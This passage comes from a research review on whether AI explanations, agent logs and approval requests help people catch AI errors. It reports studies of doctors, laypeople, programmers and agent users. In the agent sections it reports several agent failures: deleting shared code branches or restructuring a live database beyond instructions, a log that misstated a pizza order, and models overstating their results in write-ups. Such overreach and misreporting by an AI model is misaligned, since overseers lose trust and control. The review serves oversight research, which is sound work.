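Studies of specialists using other kinds of explanation have found mixed but mostly small effects. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports on 76 dermatologists who diagnosed possible melanomas with and without explanations of the AI's predictions. Their score, an average of how well they recognised melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% with the prediction alone to 82.7% with explanations (*p* = 0.013). But 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations,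 and the score doesn't measure whether the others caught more of the AI's mistakes.

An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations tailored to dermatology raised dermatologists' confidence and trust. Explanations can therefore affect experts' attitudes as they do laypeople's. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

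### How knowledge might protect people

Xu suggests that physicians and laypeople differ because they use explanations for different purposes. In an interview quoted by Zewe, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, whereas a layperson may use the explanation to form an opinion. A physician who reads that a mole has an irregular border can recall harmless moles that look the same. A layperson has little to compare it with, so they treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

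This fits Fok and Weld's argument about checking, though how easy an explanation is to check depends on the reader as well as the explanation. A radiologist may need only a few seconds to verify a sentence about a lung scan, while the patient may have no way to verify it.

The account is plausible, but these experiments don't test it directly, and some of their results fit it poorly. The laypeople whose accuracy fell by 21.1 points had also formed an opinion first, because they answered each question before seeing the AI's output. So having an opinion can't be enough, and it would have to rest on knowledge that the person trusts more than the AI's argument.

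When the AI's diagnosis was right, the radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations followed it 90.8% of the time with a correct explanation and 94.0% with an incorrect one. If they had tested the explanations against what they knew, they should have followed the AI less when its explanation was wrong. They may have checked the diagnosis against the scan and paid little attention to the reasons. Xu and colleagues likewise found that physicians' response to wrong advice did not depend on the quality of the explanation, although the dermatologists who rated that quality often disagreed with one another.

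The doctors and students in the chest X-ray experiment responded to the content of explanations, though less when the explanations were text than when they were heat maps. A correct description could still mislead them if it was used to support a wrong diagnosis, because someone who knows enough to confirm the description may not know enough to reject the diagnosis.

Expertise may help people least in catching errors where there is no fixed body of knowledge to check against. In Lane and colleagues' experiment with MIT Solve, written reasons for rejecting a proposal on subjective grounds swayed both experts and non-experts. An experienced reviewer can check whether a proposed clinic has a budget, but has no similar test for whether the idea is original enough to deserve funding.

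## Do people ask for explanations when they are optional?

Doctors in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues spent about seven more seconds on each image when it came with a written explanation, which appeared whether or not they wanted it. An on-demand explanation appears only if the user asks for it, for example by clicking "Why this diagnosis?" Doctors can read it when they have doubts and otherwise move on to the next patient.

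In *Teaming with AI*, Papenkordt (2025) gives further arguments for making explanations optional. Automatic explanations can overload people with information, and people may treat them as a sign of quality without examining them. People who ask for an explanation might value it more and read it more critically, an idea Papenkordt bases partly on Buçinca and colleagues (2021).

People usually don't think of opening an optional explanation unless they already doubt the answer, so this design works poorly for mistakes that look right.

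### Half the participants never asked

In *Navigating Transparency*, Papenkordt (2024) tested on-demand explanations with 151 non-experts. Each person did ten difficult classification tasks with an AI's advice, which was deliberately wrong on the fourth task. Everyone could request a written explanation, and one of the two groups also saw a figure for the AI's certainty.

In each group, about half the participants never requested an explanation. Education, age and attitude towards AI affected how often people asked. Task difficulty and the AI's certainty also mattered, but less than Papenkordt expected.

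People who asked for explanations relied on the AI more, about as much as people who received explanations automatically in an earlier experiment. The option to ask also made decisions slower. Papenkordt takes this as a sign of more analytical thinking, but clicking and reading take time even without hard thought, and the extra time did not consistently help people detect the AI's error. Because the AI gave only one wrong answer in ten tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit that depends on the kind of error.

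### Evidence one click away

People were much keener to open evidence in an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which is also a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026). In the experiment, 208 online workers assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, they could either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

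Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's certainty, and could click on two boxes to read the documents behind the verdict. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation, which gave reasons either for the verdict or for the AI's certainty. These explanations appeared automatically, so only the documents were optional.

Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

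| Explanation shown | Opened all the evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The researchers assigned people to the three groups at random, so this is good evidence that written explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so some people may have decided they had read enough.

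Opening fewer documents did not clearly make people worse at judging the verdicts. Their *d′* was about 1.0 in all three groups, and Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the groups used the AI's verdicts. But on a rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent, showing reasons for the verdict could have lowered the use of wrong verdicts by as much as four percentage points or raised it by as much as 12, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate rise in over-reliance.

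Participants also reported what they had based each decision on, and could name more than one thing. They named the evidence in 67.8% of decisions, the AI's explanation in 51.8%, its verdict in 41.1%, its certainty in 31.0% and their own knowledge in 20.3%. In the group without a written explanation, the "explanation" was just a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty, but people still named it in 34.4% of decisions, compared with about 60% in the other two groups.

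Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people assess the AI critically. This is plausible, but every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

The setting also encouraged people to read. The documents opened in the same window, whereas source links in chatbots usually lead to other websites, and people open those far less often. Judging claims was also the whole task, while someone who asks a chatbot a question while making dinner has less reason to open two documents. In a pilot study, people had concentrated so much on the evidence that they neglected the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim.

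### Choosing not to know

People may also choose not to read an explanation because they don't want to know what it contains. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with real loans of $10,000 from a private American lender. Participants acted as loan officers for two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat the two equally.

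According to Altiorem's research summary *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid. Before deciding, participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and, in many conditions, an explanation of it.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem puts the difference between the two groups in looking at explanations at 8.8 percentage points. It was about ten points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for unfairness.

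The gap depended on what people thought the explanations might reveal. In some conditions, Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' race and gender. Chan planned to replace those details with whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even (*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, 2025). Chan writes that the effect "faded" in these conditions, though an earlier abstract, reprinted in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), has the stronger "disappeared". Either result supports Chan's interpretation that people were avoiding uncomfortable information about discrimination, since a general dislike of reading would have affected the financial explanations too.

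This kind of wilful ignorance probably explains only part of the low demand. More than half of participants skipped the explanation, but the repayment bonus changed that share by only nine or ten percentage points. Many of those who skipped it may instead have seen no use for it or wanted to finish sooner.

The explanations did affect decisions when they showed that the AI had penalised a borrower for being non-white or female. Altiorem reports that this made people 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Those figures imply a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most people still did not override the AI. The effect remained after adjusting for how accurate people expected the AI to be, which suggests they objected to the penalty itself.

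These overrides don't show that people caught wrong predictions. Chan describes the AI's recommendation as the one that maximised profit, and a prediction can be accurate even if it relies on race or gender. As in the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, the explanation gave people a reason to think the AI was unfair, but it didn't show them which answers were wrong.

Chan's result complicates the idea that higher stakes make people check more. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus made people accept fewer wrong answers. The explanation there was a route drawn on the maze, and people who wanted to find the exit had no reason to avoid it. In Chan's experiment, an explanation could make the profitable choice harder to defend, so people who stood to gain from that choice had a reason not to look at it.

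In another part of the experiment, participants could reduce the earnings of decision-makers whose bonus depended on repayment and who had followed a biased recommendation. According to Altiorem, the penalties averaged 13.3% of earnings and were 51% higher for decision-makers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

### Missing the value of an explanation

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between profit and fairness. Participants predicted whether a borrower would repay a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, and stated the most they would pay for an explanation. To get honest answers, Chan used a standard method in which participants bought the explanation only if a randomly set price was no higher than the amount they had stated.

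The borrower had been out of work for two years, and the explanation would show whether this gap was the reason for the label. Participants first named a price without knowing why the borrower had stopped working. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the time studying full-time for a professional certificate, and named a price again.

This new information should have made the explanation more valuable. If the AI had labelled the borrower high risk because of the gap, participants could now discount its warning, because they knew the gap had a harmless cause. If the AI had based the label on something else, such as large debts, the warning still applied. Without the explanation, they couldn't tell which was true.

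Instead, the average amount people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. They may have felt they already knew enough about the borrower. When people went through the reasoning in a short tutorial, the amount rose by 23.7%. Many people therefore seem to have been able to understand the explanation's value, but did not work it out unprompted.

The same mistake could affect experts who use AI at work. For example, a nurse might know that a patient's heart rate is high because the patient has just climbed the stairs. If an AI flags the patient as at risk, the nurse could judge the alert much more easily by opening the explanation to see whether the heart rate triggered it. But the nurse may not open it because they already feel well informed.

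### Why usage data can mislead

Chatbot companies could count how often users expand hidden reasoning, but published figures are hard to find. Even complete figures would not show whether opening an explanation helps people catch mistakes, because people who open explanations differ from people who don't.

Suppose 100 people receive a wrong answer, and reading the explanation has no effect on whether they reject it. Forty of them doubt the answer, and 70% of these doubters reject it. The other 60 have no doubts, and 20% of them reject it. If 30 of the doubters and 10 of the others open the explanation, 23 of the 40 who open it reject the answer (58%), compared with 17 of the 60 who don't (28%). This difference makes the explanation look very effective, although it changed nobody's mind.

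This selection problem can also make an explanation look harmful. Papenkordt found that people who asked for explanations followed the AI more, but also that attitudes towards AI affected who asked. The explanations may have persuaded people, or people who already liked the AI may have been more interested in its reasons.

Warren and colleagues similarly found that participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Any difference between people who used the evidence and people who used the explanations would therefore partly reflect how much they trusted the AI.

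Across all participants, the paper reports that those who trusted the AI more also followed it more (a correlation of 0.43), but it reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Since the groups differed little in trust or reliance, the two results are very unlikely to both be right, and one probably has the wrong sign.

Comparing each person only with themselves would not solve the problem, because people may open explanations mainly for hard questions, where they make more mistakes anyway. Their judgments would then look worse on the questions where they opened explanations, even if the explanations helped.

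A better experiment would randomly assign people to three groups: one that never sees explanations, one that always sees them, and one that can choose. Chan's registered plan included all three arrangements, though its main outcomes were whether people chose to see the explanation and the prediction. The same design could measure how well people catch mistakes if the researchers knew which of the AI's answers were wrong.

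The first comparison would be between the group with a choice and the group that never sees explanations. If the option has no effect on people who don't use it, then:

effect on people who open = (acceptance with the option − acceptance without it) ÷ share who open

For example, suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers when they can't open an explanation and 47% when they can, and 30% of people open it. Dividing the 3-point drop by 0.3 gives a reduction of 10 percentage points among those who open it.

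The group that always sees explanations helps to show how explanations affect people who wouldn't ask for them. Suppose this group accepts 49% of wrong answers, down one point from 50%. If explanations have the same effect on willing readers whether or not they have to ask, those readers lower the overall rate by three points (30% of ten). The other 70% of people must then have raised it by two points, so their own acceptance rate rose by about three points on average. In that case, an optional explanation would be better than an automatic one.

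An option may affect people even if they don't use it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links made people more confident in their answers to questions that the AI got wrong, although most people never opened a link. A "Show reasoning" button could similarly reassure people who never press it.

Researchers could avoid this problem by randomising people after they ask for an explanation. Everyone would see the same button, but only half of those who pressed it would get the explanation, while the rest would see a message that none was available. Both groups would then consist of people who wanted an explanation. The message might make people suspicious, so its wording would need testing.

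Both designs need many participants when few people open explanations. In the three-group design, if 30% of the group with a choice open them, the difference between that group and the group without explanations is only 30% as large as the effect on those who open them. Detecting that difference takes about 11 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.3²) as it would if everyone read the explanation.

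## Does watching an AI agent's steps help people stop its mistakes?

Unlike a chatbot, whose answers have no effect until someone acts on them, an agent acts on its own. Besides its plan and log, it may show requests for approval and a final report. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to remove dead addresses from a mailing list, and it treats the address of everyone who ignored the last newsletter as dead. The owner could notice the mistake in the plan, the log or the request for approval to delete 400 addresses, but the final report comes after the addresses have been deleted.

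An agent's work also has many more places to check for mistakes than a single answer does, and the person watching has to pick out one bad step from dozens of harmless ones. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right has about a 55% chance of completing 30 steps without a mistake (0.98³⁰), if mistakes are independent and it corrects none of them.

Most steps an agent takes do no lasting damage. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its Claude model to classify almost a million actions by agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). But the exceptions can do serious damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which an agent deleted branches of code from a shared server after misreading an instruction, or tried to restructure a live database.

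In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had tried an agent that uses websites. Eight wanted to do something else while it ran and check its work afterwards.

### Operators of automated vehicles

Research on this problem began with people who supervise robots, ships and other automated machines. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposed a model of what an operator needs to see. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model has three levels of information:

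- Level 1: what the agent is doing, and its goals and plans.
- Level 2: the reasoning behind them.
- Level 3: what the agent expects to happen as a result.

For example, a driverless supply truck might show its new route (level 1), explain that a bridge on the old route is too weak for its load (level 2), and predict that it will arrive 20 minutes late (level 3).

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people play an operator directing several kinds of unmanned vehicles with advice from an agent. People performed better when the agent showed more information, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports a similar pattern from two studies. Trust rose as the displays showed more information, but adding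 the agent's uncertainty did not raise it further.

Other experiments were less encouraging. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found that the amount of information made no difference to situation awareness or workload. In one experiment in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), seeing the agent's reasoning made people less complacent, but adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again. A second experiment found little effect.

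Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, tested displays for a system that steers ships away from collisions. Transparency affected operators' awareness and performance but not their mental workload. The thesis also includes a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, which found promising effects of transparency on awareness and performance without extra workload.

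These results may not carry over to language-model agents. The designers of a ship's display choose a few important facts and decide where to put them, whereas a language model generates its own log as it works. That log can be any length, and nobody designed the display for the particular task.

### Editing the plan or approving each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two ways of involving people in an agent's work. In the study, 248 online workers were given six everyday tasks and an agent that worked in a simulated environment. The agent was based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Some people could only edit the agent's plan before it started, some could only approve, correct or replace each action as it came up, and others could do both or neither. The table shows how often the task ended with the right result.

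| Task | Agent's plan | Neither | Edit plan | Approve actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
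| All tasks | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement improved the results consistently. Approving actions helped most with the trip, where the agent had a good plan but usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, though more than three-quarters of the trips were still wrong. Editing the plan helped a little with the currency exchange, where the plan put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. But the result was significantly worse when people could edit the alarm plan, which was already correct.

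People had great difficulty recognising flawed plans. When He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, the two groups that could not edit plans trusted 87% of the good plans and 87% of the flawed ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, since the flawed credit card plan usually worked. But the currency plan never worked without editing, and between 80% and 89% of people in these groups trusted it. After the agent had carried it out, just over half still trusted the result.

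People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and approving actions affected how much effort people reported. People who did both took so much longer that the researchers paid them for an extra ten minutes in a study meant to last 30 minutes.

Going through an agent's work step by step may help more when each step is easy to inspect. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that splits its work into steps that users can inspect and change. Based on a test with 16 people, the paper concludes that users caught errors they would have missed in a review afterwards. Users could also steer the agent, so the benefit may have come from taking part in the work rather than from watching it.

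### Checking a web agent's log

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent with a log that showed its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. They could also watch the browser live and take over. Person and agent together still got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium.

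In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and guessed it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive. People in the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues similarly found raw reasoning traces tiring to read.

In a second study, people judged whether the results of an agent's finished tasks were correct. When they accepted a wrong result, they often said the agent's process had been reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct result, because an agent can visit the right website, look for the right information and still copy the wrong number.

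Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
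| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people spotted an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The acceptance counts, calculated from the paper's averages, show that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from judgments of right answers, and that people missed exactly as many errors as before. With the new display, they found errors faster but were more confident about the ones they missed. There were too few judgments to rule out a moderate effect, in either direction, on how many errors people catch. People spent almost four minutes on each answer, and several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

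A log can also be false. When one participant's agent ordered the pizza, its log listed three items added to the cart. The cart contained only two, but the participant believed the log. An agent's final report can be false too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The models achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated these results.

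Anthropic took this risk into account when it built an automatic check on the commands of its programming agent, Claude Code. The check uses the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic found that including both made the check worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The reviewer in this case was an AI, but people who read only an agent's own account of its work face a similar problem.

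### Faults that pass the tests

Programmers can check an agent better by running its code than by reading its log. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each did six short tasks with an agent that wrote code directly into their file. In two tasks the code was right. In two it failed a set of tests, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the other two it passed the tests but contained a hidden fault, such as a billing program that ignored refunds. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

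People fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did some checking beyond the required tests. But in 23 tasks they only made general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that revealed the fault. In five of those 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

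A check has to be precise to catch the fault in the billing program. Testing the program with a charge and an equal refund would expose the fault, because the balance would be above zero when it should be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not.

Tasks in which people dealt with the hidden fault took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code, so this doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

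People improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them which of their earlier solutions had failed. They may have become more suspicious or just had more practice. Four of the six tasks contained a fault, a far higher rate than most users of a good agent would encounter.

### Why people miss rare mistakes

Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators monitored reliable automation less closely. In their own experiment, a single success may have been enough to restore people's trust after a failure. When a hidden fault came straight after a task with an obvious failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one faultless task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11 (*p* = 0.046). But those 11 cases came from only six people, and across all the tasks an obvious failure did not help people detect later faults,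 so the result needs a larger study.

Missing more mistakes when they are rare can be a sensible policy. For example, a reviewer might have a *d′* of 2, which is much better than most people managed in the experiments on single answers, and set the threshold for accepting a step so as to make as few wrong decisions as possible.

| Share of steps that are wrong | Wrong steps the reviewer should accept |
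|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 2% | 83% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When only 2% of steps are wrong, a step that looks slightly odd is still probably fine, so stopping all such steps would interrupt far more correct steps than wrong ones.

This calculation assumes that stopping a harmless step is as bad as missing a harmful one. If missing a harmful step is 49 times as bad, a reviewer should be as strict when 2% of steps are wrong as they would be if half were wrong and both errors were equally bad. So the danger is greatest when people become lenient while reviewing harmless steps, such as opening files, and then are just as lenient with a step that deletes files.

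### Why approval requests lose their effect

Approval requests are meant to prevent this by making the user pause before a risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a specially prepared environment. Partway through the session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary approval request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

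Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Approving requests may have become a habit, or testers may have grown more confident that every request was safe after seeing so many harmless ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Part of the drop may also reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked quickly got through more requests and so made up more of the late results.

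The test probably makes people look more careless than they would be with their own work. Testers had no code of their own to lose, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so in this test human approval would have added very little to the check.

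Figures from everyday use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to run individual commands. That rate could reflect inattention, but a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one command in a hundred were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, perhaps because they read plans more carefully, or because they often want the work done differently even when the plan contains no mistake.

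The evidence is clearer that many people find the requests a nuisance. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched the requests off for a session or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all requests turned off.

People also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier analysis, new users let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to interrupting it in 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every action and instead step in when something goes wrong.

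That would be a sensible use of limited attention, but the data don't show whether these users catch more mistakes. Users who interrupt more may be more alert, or they may be giving the agent harder work that goes wrong more often. Counting interruptions also misses the mistakes that nobody noticed. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

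### The load on code reviewers

As a second safeguard, many software companies have a colleague review each code change before it takes effect. But agents can write changes much faster than colleagues can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer doubled, but the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

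People still reviewed more changes than before. If the number of changes doubled while the share reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, the number they reviewed rose by about half. Changes written by AI also waited longer for review than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. They received more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that they took more of the reviewers' attention without needing more rework.

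People reviewed a smaller share of the code, but the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. This counts in favour of its approach, although a company reverses a change only after someone notices a problem. A billing program that ignores refunds could pass its tests and an AI review, then stay in use until a customer complains.

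## Which designs make people check more carefully?

People can miss a mistake even when the screen shows everything they need to spot it, because they skip the explanation, skim it or approve the request out of habit. Some researchers have therefore tried to make people think before they accept an answer. Others show people the case against the answer, or make the reasoning and evidence quicker to check.

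### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes go through a checklist or take a short "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing because they push people to reason when making a decision instead of going with a first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea on AI advice with 199 online workers.

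Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the AI overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. For example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the carrots.

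Some participants saw the advice and its explanation right away. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before any advice appeared. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
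| AI's wrong choice followed | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Every group that saw the AI's advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether forcing works equally well when the AI gives only an answer.

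Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, though the dislike was mild. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system were slightly lower, and those differences were not statistically significant.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, or how much participants enjoy hard thinking. Their conclusion that people who score high on this trait benefited more is only partly true. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right choices from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. Only the high scorers also improved significantly at the full task, which included finding the best replacement. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

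### Reminders, hints and questions

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing any advice, so even the comparison group had one form of cognitive forcing.

One group got advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. Another saw highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A third got an argument or calculation without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

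| Display | Right advice taken | Wrong advice taken |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

The highlights and the unstated answers significantly reduced over-reliance, but people also seemed to take less of the right advice. The reminder was the only design that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates (*p* = 0.04), but this could easily be luck, because Bo and colleagues compared the ratio 12 times across the two tasks and several definitions of reliance. If no design had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach *p* < 0.05 about 46% of the time. The researchers also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

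The bean-jar experiment shows the drawback of friction more clearly. When the AI's estimate was worse than their own, people who had to finish its calculation themselves moved towards it 57% of the time, compared with 85% for people given ordinary advice. But when the AI's estimate was better, they moved towards it only 67% of the time, compared with 91%. Relative to the time they had spent on the question alone, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice.

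Asking people questions may not help either. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for diabetics, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with one of six aids. Questions that prompted people to reflect on the AI's suggestion did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither did asking for their own feedback. With only 18 people per aid, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

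### Stepping in only when trust is extreme

Interrupting people at every question wastes effort when the AI is right. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) intervened only when a person's trust in the AI was unusually high or low. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 rounds, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

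When people's trust in the AI fell below 5 out of 10, the AI added reasons why its answer was right. This reduced under-reliance in those rounds by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust rose above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Explanations that appeared in every round were less useful. On the science questions, a ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, without any explanation.

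These results come from groups of 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. The comparisons use rounds selected by participants' level of trust. Earlier explanations may have changed that trust, so the high-trust rounds in one group may not match those in another. People who saw supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, which may account for some of the benefit.

This design would be hard to use in a real product because users would have to rate their trust after every answer and find out each time whether the AI had been right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not do it accurately.

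### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, Miller proposed evaluative AI, a design that offers evidence for and against each option instead of recommending an answer. The user decides what to look at. A doctor could ask for the signs for and against pneumonia, then do the same for a collapsed lung. With no recommendation to accept, the doctor has to form a judgment.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the idea with 375 people in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people, such as age and education, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The study scored these estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no). For example, if someone does earn more than the median, an estimate of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04.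 Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Help | Brier score | Seconds per person assessed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

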